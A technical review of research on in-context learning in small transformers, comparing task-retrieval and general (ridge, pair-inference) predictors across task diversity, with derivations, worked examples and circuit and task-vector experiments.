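# What neural networks do between memorizing their training tasks and learning a general algorithm

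## Seen tasks, held-out tasks and the two ideal predictors

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to improve its predictions from examples in its input, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a language model that receives the French words *maison* and *chat*, each followed by its English equivalent, then *chien* with nothing after it, and produces "dog". This use of the term goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The models in that paper received as many worked examples of a task as would fit in the input, typically 10 to 100, and larger models made better use of them.

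A network that correctly answers "dog" may have learned French-to-English translation during training, in which case the examples only identify which of the rules stored in its weights to apply. Or it may have learned a procedure for inferring unfamiliar rules from examples. It is hard to tell which explanation is right for a large language model, because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training text. Researchers therefore turned to small networks and artificial tasks, where they decide exactly what the network trains on.

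In that work, a task is one rule that generates a sequence of examples, such as a regression vector or a Markov chain (a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one). Seen tasks are in the training set, and held-out tasks are not. With few seen tasks, networks usually end up treating every input as if it came from one of them. With very many, they end up close to a textbook statistical procedure that handles held-out tasks just as well. The change from the first behaviour to the second is gradual, and researchers disagree about what a network computes in between.

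They most often vary task diversity. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that researchers use this term both for the number of training tasks of one kind and for the number of different kinds, such as linear and quadratic regression in one training set. In work on memorization and generalization, it mostly means the number of tasks, so a network trained on 64 linear regression vectors has a task diversity of 64.

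### Two things called memorizing

"Memorizing" also has two meanings, and here the confusion does more damage.

The older meaning comes from meta-learning, the field that trains models to pick up new tasks quickly. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) defines complete memorization as the case where a model ignores the examples it receives for a task. Formally, $I(\hat y^*;\mathcal D\mid x^*,\theta)=0$, which means that once the query input $x^*$ and the weights $\theta$ are fixed, the prediction $\hat y^*$ carries no information about the examples $\mathcal D$. In the paper's illustration, a network must judge how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard position. Each object is a task, and the examples show that object at known angles. If the training set contains few objects, the network can recognize the object in the query picture, recall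 its standard position and never use the examples. It then fails on a new object. This shortcut works only if the query identifies the task. If the experimenter reshuffles the labels from task to task, as is common in image classification, the shortcut fails because the query alone no longer determines the answer.

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made many tasks from one collection of handwritten digits by applying a random linear map to the pixels and permuting the labels. They then trained transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on varying numbers of these tasks. With few tasks, the network showed fixed memorization, meaning it did well on a seen task from the first image and did not improve with further examples. With more tasks, accuracy rose over the course of a sequence, but only on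 seen tasks, which Kirsch and colleagues call task identification. In these experiments, the network showed the same improvement on held-out tasks, including tasks built from pictures of clothing instead of digits, only when it was trained on at least 2^13 (8,192) tasks.

Later papers use "memorizing" for what Kirsch and colleagues called identification. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defines a "memorizing predictor" as a formula that weighs every seen task by how well it fits the context and predicts accordingly. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) applies "memorization" to networks that identify which of their training Markov chains produced a sequence and then use that chain's stored transition probabilities. Because such a network has memorized the set of tasks, it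 can do this for a sequence it has never received before, and its predictions improve as the context grows.

Task retrieval is a clearer name for this behaviour. It satisfies the usual definition of in-context learning, and it is the faster way to learn on seen tasks because, as Gibson and colleagues note, picking out one chain from a known list takes a shorter sequence than estimating the chain's probabilities from scratch. However, the weights must hold every chain on the list. A network that a paper describes as "memorizing" may therefore adapt to its input very well, as long as the input comes from a seen task.

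### The regression testbed

Most of the mathematics in this area comes from linear regression, where both ideal behaviours have exact formulas. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of input-output pairs from linear functions in 20 dimensions, drawing a new weight vector for every sequence so that the supply of tasks was unlimited. On new functions, the transformer's error was close to that of least squares, the best method for this noiseless problem.

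They also checked whether the network could be reusing a weight vector from training. The best match among its 32 million training vectors would give an average error of about 0.2, while the network's error after 40 examples was below 0.001. Another network, trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors, reached a similar error, although the best match in its training set would give an error of about 0.5. Copying a single stored vector therefore cannot explain either network's low error. The check does not address a weighted mixture of many stored vectors, which can lie closer to the target than any one of them.

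The experiment that set the terms for later work limited the tasks on purpose. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew M vectors in 8 dimensions from a standard normal distribution before training and then kept that set fixed. To make a training sequence, they picked one vector $w$ from the set at random and generated up to 16 pairs. Each input $x$ is a random 8-dimensional vector, and each target is

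$$y = w^\top x + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. At every position the network receives the earlier pairs and the next input, and predicts the next target. Training minimizes the squared error of these predictions, averaged over the positions in the sequence. The main network was an eight-layer transformer, trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, which comes to 128 million sequences in all.

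Every sequence has new inputs and new noise. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) repeat this and related experiments in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* and stress that no sequence therefore occurs twice in training, and only the set of tasks is finite. The network cannot memorize particular sequences, so its training loss already measures performance on new sequences from seen tasks. For held-out tasks, Raventós and colleagues drew new vectors from the same normal distribution.

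To do well on seen tasks, a network must use the examples in its context rather than memorize one fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, unless there is only one training task. The inputs follow the same distribution in every task, so an input by itself gives no information about $w$. A network that ignored the examples could do no better than predict with the average of the training vectors.

### Deriving the two predictors

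Under squared error, the best prediction for any context is the average value of the target given that context. Because the noise averages to zero, it has the form $\hat w^\top x$, where $\hat w$ is the posterior mean of the task vector $w$, meaning its average given the examples so far. Computing $\hat w$ requires a prior, which is a distribution over tasks before any example has arrived, and the two ideal predictors differ only in this prior.

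Take first the prior that matches the training data, with probability 1/M on each seen vector $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each vector by the likelihood of the examples under that vector. With normally distributed noise, an example $(x_j,y_j)$ contributes the factor $\exp\left(-(y_j-w^\top x_j)^2/2\sigma^2\right)$. The factors for separate examples multiply, so the squared misfits add up in the exponent. Write $E_i=\sum_j (y_j-x_j^\top w^{(i)})^2$ for the total squared misfit of the $i$-th seen vector. The constant 1/M cancels, which leaves

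$$\hat w_{\text{ret}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-E_1/2\sigma^2}+\dots+e^{-E_M/2\sigma^2}}.$$

This retrieval predictor is a weighted average of the seen vectors, in which a vector's weight falls exponentially with its total squared misfit. The weights start out equal, but after several examples one vector usually has nearly all the weight. Raventós and colleagues call the formula dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. It is the regression version of Wurgaft and colleagues' memorizing predictor.

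Now replace the list of seen vectors by the whole normal distribution they came from. The logarithm of the posterior is then, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w^\top x_j)^2-\frac12\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

This expression is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is itself a normal distribution and its mean lies at its peak. The peak is the vector that minimizes $\sum_j (y_j-w^\top x_j)^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$. Setting the gradient to zero gives

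$$\hat w_{\text{gen}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $X$ stacks the example inputs as rows and $y$ lists their targets. This is ridge regression: least squares with a penalty on long vectors, which holds the estimate near zero while examples are few. It is the general predictor for this testbed. The seen vectors appear nowhere in it, so it has the same average accuracy on every new draw from the normal distribution.

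Training favours only one of the two. For any predictor $f$, the expected squared error on sequences from seen tasks splits exactly into

$$\mathbb E\left[(f-y)^2\right]=\mathbb E\left[(f_{\text{ret}}-y)^2\right]+\mathbb E\left[(f-f_{\text{ret}})^2\right].$$

The cross term vanishes because $f_{\text{ret}}$ is the average of $y$ given the context. Any predictor that differs from the retrieval predictor on these sequences therefore has a higher training loss, by exactly the mean squared difference. Ridge regression differs from it for every finite M, though the gap narrows as M grows because a large sample of vectors resembles the distribution it came from. But Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observe in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that a network can always lower its training loss a little further by specializing to the seen tasks,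 which raises its loss on others.

The best possible solution to the training problem interprets every new context as one of the seen tasks or a mixture of several, which suggests that networks should fail on held-out tasks. Trained networks nevertheless succeed on them, which Turnbull and Simon (2026) call a paradox in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. This general learning therefore cannot come from perfect optimization of the training loss.

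### A worked example

A one-dimensional example shows how the two formulas differ. Suppose the training set contains two tasks, $w=-1$ and $w=+1$, and the noise variance is 0.25 as before. The true task is held out and has $w=0.4$. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every example be $x=1$, $y=0.4$.

After one example, the squared misfit is $(0.4-1)^2=0.36$ for $w=+1$ and $(0.4+1)^2=1.96$ for $w=-1$. Dividing by $2\sigma^2=0.5$ and negating gives exponents of −0.72 and −3.92. The ratio of the weights is therefore $e^{3.2}$, or about 24.5 to 1, and the retrieval estimate is $(24.5-1)/(24.5+1)=0.92$. Each further example multiplies the ratio by 24.5. In one dimension with these inputs, the ridge estimate after $n$ examples is $0.4n/(n+0.25)$.

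| Examples so far | Weight on w = +1 | Retrieval estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 4 | above 0.9999 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

As examples are added, the ridge estimate approaches the true value of 0.4. The retrieval estimate moves away from it, and its squared error rises from 0.16 with no examples to 0.27 after one and 0.36 after four. This happens because the weights depend only on how well the seen tasks fit the data relative to each other. Neither fits well, but +1 fits better than −1, and each new example shifts more weight to it. The formula can't assign weight to any other task, so almost all of the weight ends up on +1.

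The same arithmetic shows why training favors the retrieval predictor. If the true task is the seen one, $w=+1$, and the examples are $x=1$, $y=1$, the retrieval estimate is 1.00 after a single example, while ridge gives 0.80 after one and 0.94 after four. Carroll and colleagues show that, in general, both estimates converge to the true vector on seen tasks and differ mainly early in a sequence, while there are no more examples than dimensions. On held-out tasks, the retrieval predictor converges to the wrong vector however long the sequence runs.

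### What trained transformers do

Raventós and colleagues trained their network at many values of M, keeping the number of training sequences constant. They plotted its loss beside those of the two formulas, once for seen tasks and once for held-out tasks.

With up to about 2^6 (64) training tasks, the network's loss closely follows the retrieval predictor's. This is the lowest possible loss on seen tasks, but on held-out tasks the network and the retrieval predictor both do far worse than ridge regression. With 64 tasks, the network trained on about two million sequences per task and still could not handle a new task.

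Above 2^6 tasks, the network's loss moves away from the retrieval predictor's and towards that of ridge. It becomes higher than the retrieval predictor's on seen tasks and lower on held-out tasks. Raventós and colleagues describe the change as a "smooth crossover", although it grows sharper with more training data. By about 2^15 (32,768) tasks, the network matches ridge on held-out tasks.

The retrieval predictor itself approaches ridge regression as M grows, but too slowly to explain the network's performance on held-out tasks. At 2^15 tasks the retrieval predictor is still clearly worse than ridge on held-out tasks, while the network is not, and smoothing the retrieval predictor's prior does not close the gap. The difference widens with dimension, because a fixed number of training vectors covers less of a higher-dimensional space. With 2^20 tasks, Raventós and colleagues found that the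 retrieval predictor moved further from ridge between 8 and 32 dimensions, while the network stayed about equally close.

The result does not depend on the normal distribution either. The same team drew the entries of the task vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Ridge regression is no longer the general predictor in this case, so they compared against a network trained on unlimited tasks. Networks trained on a large but finite set of tasks again approached it, and the number of tasks needed was similar to that for the normal distribution.

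The number of training tasks at which networks switch from one predictor to the other varies between experiments. Carroll and colleagues used a two-layer transformer and half the noise variance of the original experiment. At the end of training, their networks behaved like the retrieval predictor up to 128 tasks and like ridge from 362 upwards, so the range between the two regimes was far narrower than in the original experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same two regimes outside regression. In one of their settings, the network predicts the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. The retrieval predictor averages the contents of the urns seen in training, weighted by how well each fits the draws so far. The general predictor counts the colours drawn so far and adds a small constant to each count.

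These comparisons all use the network's predictions. Aswadi and colleagues instead let a trained network continue a sequence by generating its own targets, fitted a regression vector to the completed sequence, and repeated this many times. The spread of the fitted vectors indicates the range of tasks implied by the network's outputs. When a network trained on eight tasks was given an empty input, the fitted vectors clustered near the eight training vectors. As the number of training tasks increased, the spread after a given prompt moved away from the one implied by the retrieval predictor and towards the one implied by ridge regression.

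Carroll and colleagues' runs with 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two formulas, matching neither, and the same happened in the original experiment across a wide range of M above 64. Quite different computations could produce an average loss between the two curves. The network might retrieve a seen task on some inputs and estimate a new one on others, mix many stored solutions on every input, or follow a single procedure that has both formulas as limiting cases.

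## The view that networks identify a seen task and retrieve its solution

One account of the middle range is that networks learn to identify a seen task and retrieve its solution well before they learn anything more general. The idea predates the regression experiments. Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed a version for language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), and the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

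### Inferring a concept from a prompt

Xie and colleagues set out to explain why GPT-3, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", assigns the highest probability to "Polish". This was puzzling because nobody had trained it to learn from lists of examples, and such lists look little like ordinary text.

Xie and colleagues argue that predicting ordinary text already requires a skill similar to completing a list of examples. A Wikipedia biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a network must infer what kind of document it is in to predict the next word well. They call this hidden variable the concept. A list of names and nationalities points to the same concept as a biography, so a network that infers the concept can complete the list.

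In their model, a concept $\theta$ sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which is a Markov chain whose states stay out of sight and emit the visible words. Each training document comes from one concept, drawn at random. If a network fits this training distribution exactly, its prediction for a prompt is

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\,p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta .$$

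This is the retrieval predictor with concepts in place of regression vectors. If the examples put nearly all the posterior weight on one concept, the network has in effect selected it.

The difficulty is that prompts do not come from the training distribution. In a biography, "German" leads to an occupation and hardly ever to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between two examples adds misleading evidence. To show that the right concept $\theta^*$ can still win, Xie and colleagues track the average log-likelihood ratio per example,

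$$r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)} .$$

After $n$ examples, the evidence has multiplied the weight of $\theta$ relative to $\theta^*$ by $e^{n r_n(\theta)}$. If $r_n(\theta)$ settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. They prove that this happens when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\Vert\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}} .$$

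The left side adds up how far the predictions of $\theta$ differ from the correct ones over the $k$ tokens of an example, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The right side bounds the damage from the unnatural start of each example and from the separator between examples. If the inequality holds for every wrong concept, the prediction becomes as accurate as possible as examples accumulate. Longer examples help because only the left side grows with $k$. A concept too similar to $\theta^*$ may fail to satisfy the inequality, but its predictions are also similar, and the bound on the remaining error shrinks roughly as $1/k$.

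The proof assumes that $\theta^*$ is one of the concepts in the training distribution, so it does not cover new concepts. It also does not specify how many concepts there are. If the family contained every possible chain, the same integral would describe the general predictor, so this is a theory of retrieval only if the list of learned concepts is finite.

Xie and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs (an older, recurrent architecture) on 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in all, generated from a list of only five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt (64 at most) and with their length. When they trained on a single concept, extra examples didn't improve accuracy. In-context learning also failed when they trained on random transitions, even though the network saw every possible transition, and when they built prompts from five new random concepts.

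The retrieval view predicts that last failure. But five tasks is very few, and in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, networks behaved like the retrieval predictor with up to about 64. The result shows retrieval when task diversity is low, but it is little evidence about networks trained on far more tasks. Xie and colleagues themselves suggested that a language model might handle some new concepts by combining familiar parts, such as a known syntax with a known subject matter.

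One of their results also fits the theory poorly. If in-context learning follows from fitting the training distribution, networks that fit it equally well should be equally accurate. In one setting, a 12-layer transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 and an in-context accuracy of 81%, while an LSTM had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, and an accuracy of 96%. Architecture evidently affects accuracy in a way the theory doesn't account for.

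### Three phases in image classification

Kirsch and colleagues varied the number of tasks over a much wider range. Each task is a random projection of handwritten digits with permuted labels. The network receives 100 images one after another, each followed by its correct label.

They measured learning within a sequence by subtracting the accuracy on the first image from the accuracy on the last. They did this for a seen task, a held-out task made from the same digits, and a held-out task made from pictures of clothing. The test images were new to the network even in the seen task, so it could not score well there by remembering individual pictures. Three phases appeared as the number of training tasks grew.

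| Phase | Gain on a seen task | Gain on a held-out digit task | Gain on a held-out clothing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memorization | None: accurate from the first image | None | None |
| Task identification | Yes | None | None |
| General learning (at least 2^13 tasks) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fixed memorization is possible here because each task scrambles the pixels in its own way, so a single image can reveal which task it comes from, unlike a single input in the regression experiments.

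The middle row is the evidence for retrieval. A network tested in this phase only on seen tasks would appear to have learned how to learn. The phase ends at a fairly definite number of training tasks, although near that number some runs can end up still in the phase and others past it.

Kirsch and colleagues also trained a plain classifier that receives one image at a time, with no examples to learn from. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, as expected if each task takes up some room in the weights. Once transformers that received whole sequences were large enough and trained on enough tasks, they could handle a seemingly unlimited number.

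However, an accuracy gain does not show how a network achieves it. A learning procedure that worked only for the projections used in training would produce the same middle row without looking up any stored task. To distinguish retrieval from such a procedure, researchers needed a setting where they could write each strategy as a formula and compare its predictions with the network's.

### Four algorithms for Markov chains

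Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built such a setting from Markov chains in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. Before training, they drew a fixed set of $N$ random chains with 10 states each, where $N$ ranged from 4 to 2,048. They then trained a two-layer transformer to predict each next state in 512-step sequences, each freshly sampled from one of these chains.

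They describe the network's behaviour with four algorithms. Each one either retrieves stored chains or infers the transition probabilities from the context alone, and uses the frequencies of either single states or pairs of neighbouring states.

Both retrieval algorithms average the stored chains, weighted by how well each one fits the context $x_1,\dots,x_t$:

$$p(x_{t+1}=j)\;\propto\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n\,L_n\,T_n[x_t,j].$$

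Here $T_n[i,j]$ is the probability that chain $n$ moves from state $i$ to state $j$, and $p_n$ is how often chain $n$ occurs in training. The single-state version computes the fit as $L_n=\prod_i \pi_n[x_i]$, where $\pi_n$ is the long-run share of time that chain $n$ spends in each state. The pair version uses the transition probabilities, $L_n=\prod_i T_n[x_{i-1},x_i]$, and is the retrieval predictor for this setting.

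The inference algorithms store no chains. Single-state inference predicts each state with its frequency in the context so far. Pair inference looks only at what has followed the current state $i$. With $C$ possible states, it gives state $j$ the probability

$$\frac{1+\text{number of moves from } i \text{ to } j}{C+\text{number of moves out of } i},$$

which is the general predictor here.

A small example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose the training set contains two equally common chains over the states A and B. The "sticky" chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and the "switching" chain changes state with probability 0.9. The context A A A A B contains three repeats and one change, so its pair likelihood is $0.9^3\times0.1=0.0729$ under the sticky chain and $0.1^3\times0.9=0.0009$ under the switching chain, a ratio of 81 to 1.

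| Algorithm | Reasoning | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state retrieval | Both chains spend half their time in A, so they fit equally well and the prediction averages 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Pair retrieval | The sticky chain has 81/82 of the weight | 0.11 |
| Single-state inference | Four of the five states so far are A | 0.80 |
| Pair inference | The context contains no move out of B | 0.50 |

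If the sticky chain produced the sequence, the correct answer is 0.10. Pair retrieval almost reaches this value before the context includes any move out of B, because the stored chain already contains the probabilities of those moves.

Suppose instead that the sequence came from a held-out chain that stays in A with probability 0.9 but also leaves B with probability 0.9. The correct answer is now 0.90, but pair retrieval still gives 0.11. A longer context does not help, because the chain spends most of its time in A, so 82% of its steps are repeats and the weight on the sticky chain keeps growing. Pair inference is not useful until the context includes some moves out of B, but its answer does approach 0.90.

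Park and colleagues used two tests to find out which algorithm a trained network resembles. In the first, they shuffled the context, which preserves the frequency of each state but destroys the order. If the predictions get much worse, the network was using pairs of consecutive states. In the second, they gave the network a sequence from a chain outside the training set and worked out the transition matrix its predictions implied. They then compared this matrix with the training chains and with an equally large set of new random chains. The matrix should be about equally close to both sets if the network stores nothing about its training chains, but closer to the training set if the network retrieves, even though the true chain is not in that set.

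Together, the tests divided the networks into four regions, and in each region the predictions were close to those of the corresponding algorithm. Networks trained on few chains used retrieval, while those trained on many used inference. In the retrieval regions, Park and colleagues could also reconstruct the training chains' transition matrices from individual neurons, but they could not do so where the network used pair inference. They call this evidence preliminary, but it bears on the objection to Kirsch and colleagues' experiment, since a procedure that merely worked best on familiar tasks would not need to store those tasks in the weights.

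In this setting, networks seem to retrieve for as long as they can store the list of chains. When Park and colleagues made the network four times wider, it needed 16 times as many chains (2^10) before pair inference appeared. When they cut the number of states from 10 to 2, so that each chain took far less capacity to store, networks still retrieved with 2^11 chains. Larger size does not always hinder general learning, though. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, the larger networks were the ones that learned a general algorithm.

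### The retrieval circuit, step by step

Gibson and colleagues used almost the same Markov task to work out how a transformer carries out retrieval. Their network has two layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feedforward block, which processes each position separately. The task has 10 states and sequences that run to 256 steps, and the network represents each position as a vector of 64 numbers.

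To trace the circuit, they took each connection between blocks in turn, replaced the vector passing along it with that vector's average over many sequences, and measured how much the network's predictions changed. They kept only the connections that mattered, which left a sparse circuit that computes pair retrieval in three stages.

1. **Encode.** The first attention block copies the previous state into each position, so that every position holds a pair of neighbouring states. The first feedforward block turns each pair into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$.
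2. **Pool.** The second attention block spreads its attention almost evenly over the sequence and averages these vectors:

$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i).$$

3. **Decode.** The second feedforward block receives $\varphi_n$ and the current state $s_n$, and produces the probabilities of the next state from the transition matrix stored in its weights.

Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi_n$ a task vector, because it tells the decoder which chain is active.

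Plain averaging is enough for this purpose because the likelihood of a chain is a product over the pairs in the context, so its logarithm is a sum of $\log T_n[s_{i-1},s_i]$ over those pairs. If $\lambda$ had one component for each stored chain, equal to $\log T_n[s_{i-1},s_i]$, the average would contain every chain's log-likelihood divided by the length of the sequence, which is enough to apply Bayes' rule. A vector of 64 numbers cannot hold a separate component for each of 128 chains, so a real network has to compress this information.

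The feedforward block in the encoding stage is also essential. If the code for a pair were just a code for the previous state plus a code for the current one, the average over a sequence would depend only on how often each state occurs. The sticky and switching chains above both spend half their time in each state, so their averages over a long sequence would be the same. To tell them apart, the encoder has to respond to the combination of states, such as the same state occurring twice in a row, and attention alone cannot do that.

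Networks trained on many chains instead use the second attention block to find earlier occurrences of the current state in the context and read off what followed them, a mechanism known as an induction head. The attention pattern therefore distinguishes the two strategies, since attention is diffuse when the network retrieves and concentrated on matching positions when it infers.

### Testing the task vector

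Gibson and colleagues checked this interpretation of the circuit in several ways, most directly by transplanting the task vector. They ran the network on a sequence from chain A and on another from chain B, and replaced the output of the second attention block in the A run with the output from the B run. The network then predicted what chain B would do from the current state of the A sequence. This shows that the decoder gets the identity of the chain from the pooled vector and the current state from elsewhere. The same transplant worked in networks that retrieve with single-state statistics, which pool in the first layer.

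Next, Gibson and colleagues estimated how much information $\varphi$ carries about which chain produced the sequence. Identifying one of $K$ equally likely chains takes $\log_2K$ bits, or 7 bits for 128 chains. The estimate rose towards this maximum during training. It relies on an approximation to the distribution of $\varphi$. In the network with 64 chains, the estimate fell late in training, and they attributed the drop to their estimation method.

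Neither result shows what the vector contains. It could represent the likely chains, or it could be a compressed table of how often each pair has occurred, from which the decoder works out the chain. To find out, Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to read each kind of information out of $\varphi$. The two kinds overlap, so a linear decoder may recover one fairly well just because the vector holds the other. They therefore built vectors optimized to hold each kind, for comparison. The network's own vectors never held more about pair frequencies than vectors built only to identify the chain, but they held more about the chain's identity than vectors built only to record pair frequencies, provided the number of chains was small enough for the width of the network. Gibson and colleagues conclude that $\varphi$ represents the posterior, meaning the probability of each seen chain given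 the context.

The evidence for retrieval gets weaker as the number of chains rises. In the network trained on 32 chains, where the circuit was traced, the sparse circuit alone reproduces most of the network's performance. With 64 and 128 chains it no longer does, and recovering the performance takes many more connections. Transplanting the task vector still works in both of these networks, so the encode, pool and decode stages are still there, but they no longer fully describe the computation. The clearest case of retrieval therefore comes from a network trained on too few tasks to be in the middle range.

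### What retrieval gains and what it costs

The gain is speed. Gibson and colleagues compared the ideal predictors on 128 chains and found that pair retrieval comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, while single-state retrieval needs about 1,000. Pair inference matches pair retrieval only after about 10,000. Their training sequences stop at 256, so a network that could retrieve perfectly would keep its advantage to the end of every sequence.

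A longer list also slows identification very little. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes a later theoretical result that, for data from a mixture of $N$ sources, the error due to limited context is at most $\log(N)/\tau$ for a context of length $\tau$. If the actual error scales like this bound, squaring the number of sources only doubles the context needed for the same error.

Networks that retrieve the solution to a seen task fail on held-out tasks. Park and colleagues point out that the failure gets worse with longer contexts, as it did for the held-out chain in the example above.

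### The same circuit can generalize

A stripped-down model from Gibson and colleagues complicates the impression that the retrieval circuit and the induction head are separate mechanisms for separate strategies. The model keeps only the three stages of the retrieval circuit. One feedforward network receives each pair of neighbouring states directly, the model averages the results into a task vector, and another feedforward network combines that vector with the current state. The model cannot search the context for matching states, so it cannot form an induction head.

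A model trained on few chains retrieves solutions for the chains it has seen. Its loss on those chains falls below the general predictor's, but its loss on held-out chains stays well above it. When the model is trained on a very large number of chains and its task vector has about 100 numbers or more, its loss approaches the general predictor's on both seen and held-out chains.

The figure of 100 is the number of possible pairs, 10 times 10. If the encoder gives every pair its own component, the average is a complete table of pair frequencies. The decoder can then look up the row for the current state and turn its frequencies into probabilities. This is pair inference, and it uses no stored chain. But with few training chains, the model retrieved a stored chain even when its task vector was large enough to hold all 100 frequencies.

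How much the model can retrieve depends mainly on the decoder. Retrieval stopped beating pair inference at around 100 chains when the decoder had one hidden layer, and at between 1,000 and 10,000 when it had two. An extra layer in the encoder made almost no difference. Evidently the model can tell the chains apart easily, and it uses up its capacity storing their transition matrices and producing the right one.

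The full transformer can also generalize this way. When Gibson and colleagues forced its second attention block to average evenly, which rules out an induction head, networks trained on enough chains still learned pair inference if they were about 100 dimensions wide. Their standard network has 64 dimensions, too few to give every pair its own component.

The circuit's three stages can carry either a list of likely seen tasks or statistics that would work for any task, so neither the circuit nor the task vector it produces proves that a trained network is using retrieval. For the standard transformer, the evidence for retrieval is that the decoding test found the seen chains in the vector and that the network failed on chains it had never seen.

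## The view that networks blend the solutions of seen tasks

Blending means predicting with a weighted average of the solutions of several seen tasks. The retrieval predictor already does this when the examples don't yet show which seen task is active. As examples accumulate, the weight shifts toward a single task.

A stronger version of the view is that a network stores each seen task as a region of similar tasks, so its estimate can fall between seen tasks. The two versions predict similar behavior on seen tasks, where the context soon points to one of them, but different behavior on held-out tasks.

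### Averaging under uncertainty

In the earlier case with seen tasks at −1 and +1, one example from the held-out task at 0.4 was enough to end the blend almost entirely. A typical example also does this for a held-out task at $w=0$, exactly halfway between the seen tasks, even though neither seen task fits better on average. With $x=1$ and noise $\varepsilon$, a single example changes the logarithm of the weight ratio by $8\varepsilon$. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a typical example shifts the ratio to about 55 to 1 in favor of one seen task or the other. The estimate jumps to one of the two at random.

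A larger training set does not fix retrieval's failure on held-out tasks. The retrieval formula weights each seen vector by how well it fits on its own, regardless of how well the resulting average fits. With tens of thousands of seen vectors in 8 dimensions, some weighted average would match almost any new vector exactly, but the formula need not produce that average. Blending under uncertainty is therefore a feature of task retrieval and fails on held-out tasks as retrieval does.

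### The weights inside a trained network

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for this averaging in the internal activations of small transformers. They used three settings. In the simplest, each task is a loaded six-sided die, and the network predicts the next roll. The others are linear regression in 6 dimensions and Markov chains with 6 states. To measure blending, they trained each network on only three tasks.

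Their hypothesis concerns the hidden state, the list of 128 numbers that the network holds at one position after a given layer. At position $t$ it should be approximately

$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\sum_{k}\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu_{s_t},\qquad \beta_{t,k}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\beta_{t,k}=1 .$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state at that position, $\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the current token, and $\theta_k$ is the task vector of seen task $k$. The conditions on the weights $\beta_{t,k}$ make the sum a convex combination of the task vectors, so with three tasks it lies in a triangle with the task vectors at its corners. The hidden state should start near the centre of the triangle and move to one corner as the context makes the task clear.

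Yan and colleagues computed each task vector by averaging hidden states from late positions in many sequences of that task and subtracting the overall average. In new sequences, they found the weights on the task vectors that best reproduced each hidden state and compared them with the posterior, which Bayes' rule gives exactly because the three tasks are known.

The convex combination accounted for nearly all the variation in the hidden states in most layers, except early in the sequence, and its weights tracked the posterior in all three settings. In a middle layer of the Markov network, the weights explained 98% of the variation in the posterior, and the task with the largest weight was also the most probable one at every position tested. When random vectors of the same length replaced the task vectors, the weights explained only 16%. A clustering method that received no task labels recovered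 essentially the same task vectors from the hidden states after the team removed the effect of the current token.

The convex combination fits less well towards the end of the Markov network, accounting for only 60% and 52% of the variation in the last two layers. By that depth, the hidden state mostly encodes the upcoming prediction, and the task no longer has a separate direction.

### Steering the blend

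Yan and colleagues overwrote the weights to test whether the network uses them, because a match between the weights and the posterior does not prove that it does. At each position, they chose random target weights, replaced the part of the hidden state that lies in the plane of the task vectors with the blend of those vectors given by the target weights, and left the rest unchanged. If later layers use the blend, the network's output should approach the three tasks' correct predictions mixed with the same weights.

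| Setting | Measure of distance from the target mixture | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Markov chains | KL divergence | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Linear regression | Root mean squared error | 2.8 | 1.1 |

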